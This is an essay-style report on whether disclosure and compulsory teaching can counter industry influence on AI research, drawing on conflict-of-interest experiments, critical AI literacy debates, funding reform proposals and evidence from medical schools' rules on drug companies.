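Meta's role in the election studies was public. Its employees were listed as authors, and anyone could find out who had paid for the research. But readers didn't know about a change in the algorithm, so they couldn't correct for it, and a better conflict of interest statement would not have helped them do so.

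Disclosure may not work even when the conflict of interest itself is the problem. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested disclosure with 147 students and six jars of coins. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away and earned money for guessing its value accurately. "Advisers" could examine the jar closely, knew it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value to an estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, a note under the advice disclosed this conflict of interest.

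Cain's dissertation gives the results, which are averages across jars that held $18.16 on average:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

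Advisers exaggerated more when estimators had been warned about the conflict of interest. The warning led estimators to discount the advice by only about $2.50 more, while the advice itself rose by $4. The average estimate of $18.14 was close to the true value only because the inflated advice happened to offset people's tendency to guess too low. Individual guesses were further from the truth. The differences in earnings between hidden and disclosed conflicts were less certain, falling just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

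Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect, or they may feel less guilty because the other person knows about the conflict. Neither applies easily to research, because scientists publish evidence that others can check, and a reputation for exaggeration can damage a career. But a researcher who discloses a grant may well feel no further duty to readers.

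Later experiments gave mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review several in which disclosure reduced bias, for example because advisers could build a reputation or recipients could punish bad advice. They object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, and point out that most biased advisers in medicine sincerely believe their advice. Cain is defending earlier work here, but the objection is strong and applies at least as well to academic research. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had to protect their reputations, and concluded that compulsory disclosure could still make bias worse.

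The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014). When advisers could choose how to be paid, 63 percent accepted a conflict of interest if it would stay hidden, but only 33 percent did if they had to disclose it. Disclosure also raised the share of advice recipients who answered correctly from 14 to 35 percent. When advisers couldn't avoid the conflict, however, disclosure again made their advice worse.

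Disclosure might therefore discourage some academics from taking company money they don't need. It would probably have less effect in fields where ties are so common that nobody is embarrassed by them, or where a company has the only data. The participants who avoided a conflict of interest in the experiment also gave up very little, whereas a professor who did so might lose the money for a doctoral student's salary.

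The best test with real manuscripts comes from medicine. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 838 reviewers at an emergency medicine journal to see or not see authors' conflict statements. Across 1,480 manuscripts, the statements had no detectable effect on the reviewers' ratings of quality. The reviewers said that conflicts were important and that they could correct for them. Yet the scores they said they would have given in the other group were almost identical to their actual scores, according to a summary of the trial, *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, 2019).

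Some reviewers may have looked at the methods, found them sound and rightly ignored the funding. Another likely reason, according to UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019), is that journals don't tell reviewers what to do with the information. A reviewer who learns that Google paid for a study can't calculate how much to lower its score.

Disclosure can be useful without anyone doing that calculation. An editor who knows about reviewers' ties can make sure that at least one has none, and a public funder can set money aside for independent groups. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend both uses, and suggest a shared database so that journals don't have to rely on authors' memories. Nobody seems to have tested whether these measures improve research, but they avoid the main weakness that the experiments found because they don't depend on readers to guess how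 biased a paper is.

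## The proposal to require teaching about industry influence

Färber and Tampakis end their comparison of company and academic papers with ten measures for keeping a balance between industry and academia. The tenth supports "mandatory courses or course content in schools and universities" to make students aware of industry influence on AI research and help reduce the resulting bias. One argument for such teaching is that a conflict of interest statement is of little use to readers who don't know what companies can ask for in return for their money.

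### One sentence in a list of ten measures

The whole proposal is one sentence long. Färber and Tampakis say they can support "the recommendations" for such courses. They cite sources for most of the other measures, but don't say who made these recommendations. Their conclusion sums up the measures in four points and doesn't mention teaching. They don't say who would teach the courses, how long they would last, or whether everybody should take them or only AI students.

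Färber and Tampakis also propose measures that would bring students closer to companies, such as joint training programmes, internships and mentoring run by universities and companies. They suggest that governments subsidise companies that provide computing power for academic research. It is reasonable to want students to work with companies and also to understand the risks, but the students on these internships would need the course most.

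Earlier versions of the proposal are hard to find. Abdalla and Abdalla, whom Färber and Tampakis cite, ended with four recommendations, none of them a course. Kirkham (2022), in *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, made seven proposals about matters such as grants, promotions and peer review, but none about teaching. Some people were already discussing how to teach the ethics of technology, a much broader subject, and a report by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021) includes interviews with three of them. Later writers have mostly asked for something broader too.

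### The wider case for critical AI literacy

*Critical AI literacy* is teaching that covers who makes AI, who profits from it and where claims about it come from, as well as how to use it. Olivia Guest and Iris van Rooij, cognitive scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, are among its most determined supporters. In June 2025 they and other academics published an *Open Letter* (2025) demanding that Dutch universities keep AI out of their software, ban it from student assignments, stop repeating the industry's hype, let staff enforce these principles in their own work, and support critical thinking about AI. The letter also asked universities to reconsider their direct financial relationships with AI companies, but it did not ask for a compulsory course.

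*Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia* (Guest, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 18 authors, followed as a preprint in September. It argues that society accepted tobacco, combustion engines and social media too easily, that scientists now regret their own part in this, and that universities are repeating the mistake with AI. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Van Rooij warned that the AI industry pays for much AI research and could distort scientific knowledge. In a summary for a seminar at Universiteit Leiden (2026), the group complained that companies bundle chatbots with software updates and that staff and students have no say.

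Guest and colleagues reject several common assumptions, including that universities must embrace AI because it is the future, that this wave of hype is unlike earlier ones, and that all students now cheat or need AI. They also object to terms such as "generative AI", which they say are designed to dazzle people and avoid scrutiny. They conclude that universities must counter the industry's marketing, hype and harm, and protect critical thinking, expertise, academic freedom and scientific integrity.

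Much of this argument concerns the use of AI at universities, which is separate from who funds research. Whether a university lets students use chatbots for essays doesn't determine whether it accepts company grants or teaches students about company funding. The proposal by Färber and Tampakis therefore depends on only a small part of the argument and could be right even if the rest is wrong.

Some of the researchers' other claims are now dated. In 2025 Radboud University quoted them as saying that AI could not produce real academic work, but a year later mathematicians were deciding how to deal with hundreds of manuscripts from an OpenAI model. The warning about funding has held up better because a company can influence research whether or not its products work.

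*Against the “Against”* (Replication Index, 2025), a reply written with help from ChatGPT, objects that Guest and colleagues treat all use of AI as uncritical. It argues that people should also read journal articles and textbooks critically, yet nobody concludes that universities should do without them. This is a fair objection to a ban, but it also supports teaching, since students have to learn somewhere how to use AI critically.

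A follow-up paper from the same group names five critical AI literacies. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on education technology, lists them as conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality, respecting expertise and slow science. He complains that one could equally well build such a list around peace or gender equality. None of the five is specifically about research funding, so the list is little help to someone planning a course on that subject. In another post, Downes says that Guest and colleagues attack the wrong target and that university values such as openness need a direct defence.

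### The case for teaching everyone to use AI

Many university leaders instead give priority to teaching students AI itself. Ravi Pendse, the University of Michigan's chief information officer, told a conference in April 2025 that no student should graduate without a core AI course or "a significant exposure to AI tools". Times Higher Education's *No student should graduate without being taught AI, leaders told* (2025) reports his view that universities would otherwise be doing their students a disservice. Students who have never used AI tools could be at a disadvantage if employers expect them to know how.

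Another dispute is whether students should use generative AI before they learn to question it. Hazel Farrell and Ken McCarthy argue in a 2025 manifesto that students must learn with it first. Dawsonite's *What We Must Do About AI In Education* describes a critical response, which argues that people can judge a technology without using it first. The right order probably depends on what students are trying to find out. They can learn how often a chatbot invents references by using it and checking its answers, but using it won't show them whether its maker paid for a study of its accuracy.

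Several writers want students to learn who makes AI tools and why, as well as how to use them. Times Higher Education's *Reshaping universities to suit the untested AI economy is wrong* proposes letting students experiment with AI while teaching them that companies design the main tools for commercial purposes. SGSSS's *Critical GenAI Literacies*, guidance from a Scottish graduate school for social scientists, begins its key questions with who makes the models and why. Angelis (2026), in *Students need critical AI literacy*, makes a similar case at the University of Pittsburgh, which has a partnership with Amazon's cloud business.

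A general course of this kind could still leave out industry's influence on research. It might explain how OpenAI makes money from ChatGPT without mentioning that the company gives academics free access or helps to organise the study of its own mathematical results. Most students don't need those details, but future AI researchers will have to deal with such offers.

### Knowledge, behaviour and rules

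A compulsory course could aim to teach students the facts, change how they act as researchers, and eventually lead the field to change its rules. Färber and Tampakis mention the first two aims in their single sentence. A course could achieve one aim without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Knowledge is the easiest to test. Students could read an unfamiliar paper before the course and a different one six months after it, list the authors' industry ties, and explain what these do and don't show. If the share who do this well rises from 40 to 70 percent, but only from 40 to 50 percent among similar students who haven't taken the course, the course would account for 20 of the 30 percentage points. Graders should also mark down students who treat every tie as proof of bias, because a course could easily teach that by accident.

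Researchers would have to follow students into their careers to find out whether a course changes behaviour. In the study of social media research, roughly three in five papers with a disclosable tie didn't mention one. If a course reduced that share from 60 to 50 percent, a trial would need nearly 400 papers with ties from people who had taken the course, and as many from people who hadn't, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if papers from the same laboratory tended to be alike. Several universities would have to run the trial together, ideally choosing at random which of them introduced the course first.

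Disclosure is also the simplest behaviour to measure. Nobody keeps a list of the contracts that researchers refused or the topics they would have chosen without company money.

Evidence that teaching had achieved the third aim would be changes in conference and university policies, and documents showing who pushed for them. Some conferences have already changed their rules without a compulsory course, as NeurIPS did on disclosure and FAccT did on sponsors. Teaching might make such changes more likely once former students sit on the committees, but that could take ten years or more, and the course's contribution would be very hard to measure. For now, the closest evidence comes from medical schools' teaching about drug companies and from ethics courses in computing degrees.

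### A ten-hour unit and one exercise

Färber and Tampakis don't outline a syllabus, but existing studies of industry influence offer plenty of material. A unit of five two-hour classes could fit inside a research methods course:

1. Students trace the funders and employers behind a paper they have already read for another course.
2. They recalculate the citation lead of company papers without Google, and practise telling selection from persuasion.
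3. They compare the terms of Meta's election studies with those of the Pymetrics audit, and work out who controlled the questions, the data and the publication.
4. They write a disclosure.
5. They debate whether their own department should take company money, after drawing lots for sides.

The fourth class could use an invented case. Lena, a doctoral student, was a paid intern at a company called Norvane from June to August 2022. In November 2026 she submits a paper that compares how accurately Norvane's chatbot and a competitor's answer medical questions. The company gave her laboratory $5,000 in free access to its model, and in October she applied for a job at Norvane. Her supervisor, the only other author, has no ties to either company.

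Lena's first draft reads, "The authors declare no competing interests." The internship is too old to count under the three-year period at *Nature* or the four-year period at *PNAS*, but *Science* goes back five years. The free access and the job application are recent, so the draft would mislead readers of any of these journals. Her second draft, "One author has worked in industry," is true, but readers can't tell from it that the company made one of the models. A good third draft would be:

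> L.B. was a paid intern at Norvane, which makes one of the models in this study, from June to August 2022. She applied for a job there in October 2026. In 2026 Norvane gave our laboratory $5,000 in free access to its model. The company did not choose the questions, see the results before submission or have a right to approve the paper. The other author has no ties to Norvane or its competitor.

Lena includes the internship even if the journal would let her omit it, because the paper is about that company's product. Before describing Norvane's role this way, she has to read the terms of the free access to confirm that the description is true. She should also check whether her old contract limits what she can publish.

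The class then turns to her results, since an honest disclosure can accompany a biased comparison. In the coin-jar experiment, advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed a conflict. Lena began with 220 questions and removed 20 that she considered ambiguous:

| Correct answers | Norvane | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions she kept | 168 (84%) | 160 (80%) |
| 20 questions she removed | 5 | 15 |
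| All 220 questions | 173 (79%) | 175 (80%) |

Norvane's model leads by four points without the 20 questions and trails by about one point with them. Lena may have had good reasons to remove them, but readers can't learn from her disclosure that removing them changed which model came first. She should publish the 20 questions and ask somebody with no ties to either company to judge whether they are ambiguous, without showing that person how the models answered. A teacher can mark an answer on these points without asking what students think of Norvane.

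### Objections to making it compulsory

Computing degrees are already crowded. A three-year European bachelor's degree takes at least 4,500 hours of work, so a ten-hour unit would be about 0.2 percent of that. But people who want more teaching on privacy, security or energy use can make the same argument, and 20 such units would add up to 200 hours. Supporters therefore have to show that this subject deserves the time more than others do. The case is easier to make for teaching doctoral students, who may soon have to decide about grants and internships, than for teaching first-year undergraduates.

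Students may also find the course politically one-sided. Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, the page of a project whose members already teach such courses, describes AI as a means to "hollow out our public institutions". The project aims to help people resist or reclaim AI. Academics are free to take that position, and students can choose a course that does. But in a compulsory course, students who disagree can't leave and may suspect that their grade depends on agreeing.

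Teachers can reduce this problem by including evidence in companies' favour, such as the high citation rates of joint papers and the Norwegian survey in which professors with industry funding published more. Students who defend industry funding well should be able to get top marks. A course on using AI tools may not be neutral either. Miriam Reynoldson, a learning designer at RMIT University in Australia, argues in EducationHQ's *AI literacy is far from the ticket to students’ future success* that calls for AI literacy often serve to increase adoption of particular products.

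Many of the available teachers have industry ties. Of the 85 AI professors whom Abdalla and Abdalla could classify, only ten had no tie to Big Tech. Some people who teach AI ethics outside universities also have industry ties. Abhishek Gupta, who founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute to spread AI ethics literacy, was also a machine learning engineer at Microsoft, as his biography in the institute's report stated.

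Companies also help design teaching. *Google, AI Literacy, and the Learning Sciences* (2026) announces a symposium on partnerships between Google and education researchers, which have produced a curriculum, a digital game and an online tool. The researchers count critical engagement as part of AI literacy and promise to examine the partnerships critically. A better test would be whether such a partnership produced a lesson on how Google chooses which academics to fund.

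Barring everyone with industry ties would leave very few teachers and exclude people with first-hand experience of company contracts. It would be more practical for teachers to disclose their ties in the first class and use them as an example. A colleague from history or sociology with no such ties could help plan the course and mark the work.

A course could also make students feel responsible for a problem they can't solve. Kirkham points out that companies influence grants, datasets and jobs, and that doctoral students often find internships through their supervisors' connections. Lena can easily write an honest disclosure, but turning down the free access might mean giving up the study. Students who know how other conferences handle sponsors can ask their own conference to do the same, but nobody should expect them to give up a salary. Universities may even welcome a course because ten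 hours of teaching cost very little and let them avoid harder decisions, such as refusing a company's grant, which could mean losing several doctoral posts in a department.

### Changing the rules instead

Kirkham wants to stop companies from influencing academic careers at all. He notes that Microsoft was a listed partner on more than £340 million of funding from EPSRC, the UK's public funder of engineering and physical sciences research. Microsoft didn't necessarily pay any of that money, but the figure suggests how much public funding goes to projects linked to one company.

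Under his version of blind allocation, a company could pay for research on a subject, but independent reviewers would choose the projects without knowing who had proposed them. The money would go to organisations instead of named professors. This would make it harder for a company to reward researchers it likes, and it would protect students, including those who need a job and can't risk offending a sponsor. But the company would still choose the subject, and in a small field reviewers can often guess who wrote a proposal.

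Kirkham would limit companies' influence over what academics study by taxing their grants. If a university charged 40 percent, for example, a £100,000 grant would provide £60,000 for the company's subject and £40,000 for research that industry is unlikely to fund. Companies might respond by giving less or by moving to universities without the charge, so the charge would work best if many universities introduced it together. He would also stop universities from counting company money when they judge an academic's performance, which would cost almost nothing and remove one reason to seek the money.

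For public grants, he suggests bringing in company partners only after the funder has chosen the winners. In one of its rounds, the Genesis Mission instead required large teams to have a private-sector partner before they applied.

Some of Kirkham's other proposals would do more damage. He thinks that papers supported by large companies shouldn't count as full publications toward promotion, and that conferences and journals should reject research that relies on data other academics can't get on fair terms. The first rule could penalize students for taking a good internship. The second would probably have kept Meta's election studies out of *Science*, and readers would have lost the experiments, flawed as they were. Kirkham doesn't test any of these measures, so their effects are as uncertain as those of a course.

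More public funding would give researchers an alternative to company money. Färber and Tampakis want public computing systems that are good enough for universities to match companies' research without company help, better-paid fellowships, and data storage that no company controls. They admit that career reforms can disappoint. Germany introduced junior professorships in 2002, but postdocs reported that the reforms made only a marginal difference.

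*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities cannot compete at the technological frontier and should concentrate on evaluating and curating knowledge. This would be much cheaper than building rival systems. But academics need access to companies' models to evaluate them, which makes Kirkham's proposal for legal access rights more important. Under that proposal, an independent body would decide which researchers could examine a company's systems, even if the company found the research inconvenient.

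Public money can come with pressure too. According to *How universities can extract themselves from the grips of corporations and Trump* (Leber, 2026), the Trump administration has frozen billions of dollars in grants and demanded compliance from universities. Researchers with several kinds of funder are safer than those who depend entirely on a government or a company.

Open funding records, which Abdalla and Abdalla recommended, would cost less than any of these funding schemes. They wouldn't change who gets the money, but they would make disclosures easier to check. They would also make a compulsory course easier to evaluate, because researchers could compare graduates' disclosures with a fuller record instead of searching hundreds of CVs.

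## How medical schools teach about drug companies

Medicine has already had a version of this debate. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe has called for "specific, mandatory training" to make health professionals aware of how drug companies promote their products. *Teaching medical students how to interact with the pharmaceutical industry* (Farah and Bilszta, 2022) says the Assembly gave no guidance on how medical schools should do this. Schools have tried lessons and rules, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

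### Why medicine acted

Doctors rely on clinical trials to choose treatments, and companies pay for many of these trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, examined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, a non-profit network that reviews medical evidence, published the review. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

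| Company-sponsored studies compared with others | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that match the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |

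A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 studies with other funding favour a product, about 64 out of 100 company-sponsored studies do. For overall conclusions, the comparison is 50 to 67. This difference is called the funding effect. The evidence on harms is too limited to show a difference in either direction.

Poor methods don't seem to explain the funding effect. Company-sponsored studies did as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and reporting all their planned outcomes. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that sponsorship causes a bias that the standard checks of study quality miss.

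In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, listed several ways this could happen, including how sponsors frame the question and present the conclusions. For example, a carefully run trial can compare a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. Selection could also explain part of the effect, since a company has little reason to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. Bero called the evidence "definitive", but the review rated its evidence as moderate in quality for results and low for conclusions.

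More recent figures show the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92 percent of the trials funded only by companies and in 80 percent of those with mixed funding.

The other worry was marketing, and medical schools' lessons and rules mostly address it. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices* reviews nine studies of gifts to doctors. Five linked gifts to more frequent, lower-quality or more expensive prescribing, and three had mixed results. Four of the nine had a high risk of bias.

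Drug companies reach doctors while they are still students. According to an earlier review that Farah and Bilszta cite, between 70 and 100 percent of medical students in their clinical years had some contact with drug companies. Almost two-thirds thought that gifts and sales representatives couldn't bias them.

### Lessons about drug promotion

People often discuss lessons about drug companies together with rules on gifts and sales visits, although a school can have one without the other. *To what extent do educational interventions impact medical trainees' attitudes and behaviors* (2007), for example, reviews ten studies of teaching and two of rules. It concludes that well-designed seminars and role play can change trainees' attitudes and behaviour, but that nobody knew whether the changes lasted.

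Fifteen years later, Farah and Bilszta found only 11 studies of such teaching for medical students. The lessons took between 40 minutes and 14 hours, and only two courses were clearly compulsory. Ten of the 11 were single-school studies. All 11 reported success, usually because students had become more sceptical of marketing or better at finding faults in advertisements.

This unanimous success is weaker evidence than it seems. Only four of the 11 studies compared the students with others who had not had the lessons. Teachers may also be less likely to publish the results of a course that failed. Farah and Bilszta did not assess the quality of the studies. All 11 relied on questionnaires or tests, so none measured what the students went on to prescribe.

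Some effects on students' opinions and skills lasted at least a year. In the largest study, by Kao and colleagues, students at several American medical schools were still more likely than a comparison group to think that marketing influences prescribing. In India, Sayyad and colleagues found that, a year after the course, students were still better at spotting advertisements that broke World Health Organization guidelines.

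The longest follow-up is *A follow-up study on the effects of an educational intervention* (Civaner, 2020). Civaner taught a 14-hour elective to 123 second-year students at a Turkish medical school that did not restrict drug promotion. The students critiqued advertisements, drafted regulations and practised a sales meeting with a real company representative. They answered the same ten questions before the course, just after it and four years later, when Civaner also surveyed 518 classmates who hadn't taken the course.

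The table gives the median answers to four of the statements:

| Statement | Before | After | Four years later | Classmates without the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gifts such as pens can't influence prescriptions | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Company money for scientific meetings is a good thing | Agree | Not sure | Agree | Agree |
| Many drugs would not exist without company-funded research | Agree | Not sure | Agree | Agree |
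| I am not able to cope with marketing methods | Agree | Agree | Not sure | Agree |

The lesson about gifts lasted, even among students who had seen a lot of marketing. Their doubts about company money for conferences had gone by the sixth year. Civaner suggests that students had learned from senior doctors, who accepted such money as normal. The course may also have made students overconfident. It was meant to teach them that nobody is immune to marketing, but by their final year they were more confident than their classmates that they could cope with it.

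The result on company-funded research, which matters most for AI, is unclear. According to the paper's summary, students stopped opposing it. One table supports this, but another shows the same sixth-year students still opposed. The two tables also conflict on a statement about refusing to meet sales representatives. Both contradictions would disappear if Civaner had reversed the scoring of these two statements in one table.

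The course was also an elective, so it may have attracted students who were already more sceptical. Civaner could not match individual answers over time because the students had forgotten the nicknames they used on the first survey.

Newer studies haven't filled the gap. *Assessing the effects of online educational intervention on pharmaceutical promotions* reports that an online module changed the attitudes of medical and pharmacy students in Pakistan, but the study only compares their answers before and after. Most students probably get less teaching than the students in these studies did. *Knowledge, attitude and skills before and after a module on pharmaceutical promotion* (Shankar, Singh and Piryani, 2012) cites a survey in which many schools spent only about two hours on the subject.

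### Rules on gifts and sales visits

Researchers have better evidence about rules because they can check what doctors prescribe. *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing* (King, Essick and colleagues, 2013) examined prescriptions written from July 2008 to March 2009 by graduates of 14 American medical schools that had restricted gifts from drug companies by 2004. It covered three newly marketed psychiatric drugs, none of which was a breakthrough.

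Graduates who had studied under the rules might prescribe differently from earlier graduates simply because they were younger. King and colleagues therefore used *difference-in-differences*, the same subtraction as in the example of funded and unfunded vision researchers. They took the gap between earlier and later graduates of the 14 schools and subtracted the gap between similar groups from 20 schools that introduced rules only in 2008, after both groups had left.

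The table shows each new drug's share of all prescriptions for its type of medicine:

| Drug and schools | Earlier graduates | Later graduates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisdexamfetamine (a stimulant), schools with early rules | 7.4% | 5.9% | −1.5 points |
| Lisdexamfetamine, comparison schools | 8.3% | 9.1% | +0.8 points |
| Paliperidone (an antipsychotic), schools with early rules | 1.7% | 0.5% | −1.2 points |
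| Paliperidone, comparison schools | 1.2% | 1.4% | +0.2 points |

For the stimulant, the difference between the differences is −1.5 − 0.8 = −2.3 percentage points. For the antipsychotic it is −1.4 points.

King and colleagues then adjusted for the doctors' specialties, how patients paid and other factors. They reported odds ratios, where the odds are prescriptions for the new drug divided by prescriptions for older ones. The rules were associated with 56 percent lower odds for the stimulant (an odds ratio of 0.44) and 75 percent lower odds for the antipsychotic (0.25). For the third drug, the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, the odds ratio was 1.54, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.03, so the study found no reliable effect.

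These estimates are imprecise. Only 102 doctors in the study prescribed the antipsychotic. The unadjusted percentages for the stimulant give an odds ratio of about 0.71, so the adjustments account for much of the reported effect. However, many of the 14 schools had rules because state laws or military regulations required them, which makes it less likely that the schools were unusual to begin with.

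The study is also limited as evidence for teaching, because schools may have taught students about marketing when they introduced the rules, and King and colleagues could not separate the effect of the teaching from that of the rules. One member of the team, Joseph Ross, also worked on a scorecard that grades such rules and declared a grant from one of the scorecard's funders.

Yeh, Austad and colleagues found no lasting effect of strict school rules in *Medical Schools' Industry Interaction Policies Not Associated With Trainees' Self-Reported Behavior*. In 2011 they surveyed doctors in their third year of hospital training and analysed the 426 whose schools' rules they had enough information about. Graduates of strict schools were as likely as others to accept gifts and meals, talk to sales representatives and prefer brand-name drugs. The researchers suggest that the hospital where doctors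 train may matter more than their medical school.

Both studies could be right. Yeh and colleagues relied on doctors' self-reports and their answers to four invented cases, and they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect modest effects. King and colleagues examined actual prescriptions, but for only three drugs.

The evidence for workplace rules is more consistent. *Does exposure to conflict of interest policies in psychiatry residency affect antidepressant prescribing?* (Epstein, Busch and colleagues, 2013) found that hospital training programmes with the strictest policies reduced psychiatrists' prescribing of reformulated antidepressants by 3 percentage points more than those with the least strict policies.

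In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) examined 16 million prescriptions, including those of 2,126 doctors at 19 academic medical centres that had restricted sales visits. The promoted drugs' market share had averaged 19.3 percent. After the restrictions, it fell by 1.67 percentage points among doctors at these centres, relative to its change among similar doctors elsewhere.

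Enforcement seems to explain much of the difference. Prescribing changed at eight of the eleven centres that restricted gifts, limited representatives' access and had a way to enforce the rules, but at only one of the eight that lacked at least one of these elements. The comparison covers only 19 centres, but it is a good reason not to judge a policy by its wording alone.

Bans also appear to work better than disclosure. *Gifts and influence* (King and Bearman, 2017) compared American states and found that disclosure rules reduced prescribing significantly less than bans or limits on gifts. This fits the coin-jar experiment, in which disclosure made biased advice worse.

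### A scorecard run by students

Medical students helped bring about some of these rules. In 2002 the American Medical Student Association (AMSA) began a campaign asking students to sign a pledge and to get their information from independent sources instead of sales representatives. According to *The “PharmFree” Campaign*, students who signed received pens and badge holders with the campaign's name on them, much like the gifts drug companies gave out.

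In 2007 the American Medical Student Association (AMSA) began to grade medical schools publicly on their rules about gifts, sales visits, consulting and other ties with drug companies. The 2010 scorecard gave 19 schools an A, 60 a B, 24 a C, 18 a D and 26 an F, as American Medical News (2011) reported. Twelve of the schools with an F had refused to submit their policies. The scorecard also covered teaching, and by then nearly a third of schools taught about conflicts of interest.

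The share of medical schools with strict conflict-of-interest policies rose from 10 percent in 2008 to 27 percent in 2011, according to a database cited in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Conflicts-of-Interest Policies for Academic Medical Centers*. *Content and strength of conflict of interest policies at Scandinavian medical schools* says that media attention to the students' scorecard influenced several American schools. But the medical schools' association had published recommendations in 2008, and the drug industry's trade body had told companies to stop giving certain gifts, so the students were not solely responsible for the change.

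*The updated AMSA scorecard of conflict-of-interest policies* (Carlat, Fagrelius and colleagues, 2016) reports that AMSA made its criteria stricter in 2014, when it invited all 160 American medical schools to take part. *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies* (Bhat, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) graded 30 highly ranked schools on their 2023 policies and gave none an A. Average scores had hardly changed since 2014, but the number of schools with a model curriculum on conflicts of interest had fallen from nine to one.

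That fall may partly reflect missing information, because only 11 of the 30 schools sent their policies and the team searched public websites for the rest. Most schools described their teaching vaguely, and some didn't mention any. Even so, the result suggests that a compulsory course may not stay in place once people stop campaigning for it.

Bhat and colleagues also found that 17 percent of the deans they examined and 19 percent of the directors of students' hospital placements took money from industry in 2023. Civaner suspects that students learn how to deal with companies mainly by watching senior doctors. If so, these payments may undermine what schools teach.

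### What carries over to AI

The biggest difference is that medical schools' lessons and rules mostly deal with marketing to future prescribers, while the worry in AI is companies' effect on research. A medical school can ban free pens and lunches without giving up any science, but an AI department that refused free computing time might have to drop experiments. Bhat and colleagues complain that critics of conflict of interest rules often confuse marketing ties with research partnerships. Supporters of teaching AI students about industry influence could make the same mistake by treating results on gift bans as evidence about research grants.

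In medicine, researchers can also count prescriptions as an outcome. King and colleagues could compare how often thousands of doctors, years after graduating, prescribed a new drug rather than older alternatives. AI research has no such outcome, and a change of research topic is much harder to judge than a prescription for an expensive drug that offers little extra benefit.

The funding effect itself would be easier to study in AI. Many papers compare one company's model with another's on the same test, much as a drug trial compares two treatments. Researchers could collect these papers and check whether a company's model wins more often when that company paid for the work. They would still have to account for selection and for unpublished comparisons that the sponsor's model lost.

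Medicine also has laws and institutions behind its rules. Doctors need a licence, which a licensing body can take away, but anyone can do AI research. US companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database, Open Payments, which Bhat and colleagues used to check for payments to the deans. AI has no equivalent database.

Lawsuits also give drug companies a reason to be careful, and they give teachers concrete cases to discuss. In 2022 Biogen paid $900 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had paid doctors kickbacks to prescribe its drugs, according to *Tackling the excesses of pharmaceutical marketing and promotion* (Gupta, Ramachandran and Ross, 2024). Biogen admitted no wrongdoing. AI has no similar record of lawsuits over payments to researchers, or of internal documents made public through lawsuits, as happened with tobacco.

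Medical schools' experience with timing probably applies to AI students too. Civaner's students changed some of their views once they worked in hospitals, and Yeh and colleagues found no detectable effect of strict school rules a few years after graduation. AI students' views may shift in a similar way during a company internship or in a laboratory that depends on company money. This is another reason to teach students shortly before their first internship or grant application, and to remind them later.

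Departments would also need rules for the course to refer to, and people who know those rules. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* describes interviews with clinical researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, fewer than half of whom could describe their institution's policy. Ten minutes on the local rules might be the most useful part of a course, and a teacher could easily test whether students remembered them.

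AI students could copy the scorecard without waiting for a law or a new course. They could grade universities on whether they publish their company funding, let sponsors delay papers, or allow professors to supervise students on projects for companies the professors own shares in. But a scorecard mainly measures how well policies are written. In 2023, 29 of the 30 medical schools had model policies on enforcement, and Bhat and colleagues could not check whether any of them enforced their rules.

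## Ethics courses in computing degrees, and the companies that fund teaching

Computing departments already teach ethics, so a lesson on industry influence could use part of the required ethics time and may not need a separate course. The main American rules on curricula, accreditation and research training leave room for such a lesson, but none requires teaching about company funding of research.

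### What students already have to learn

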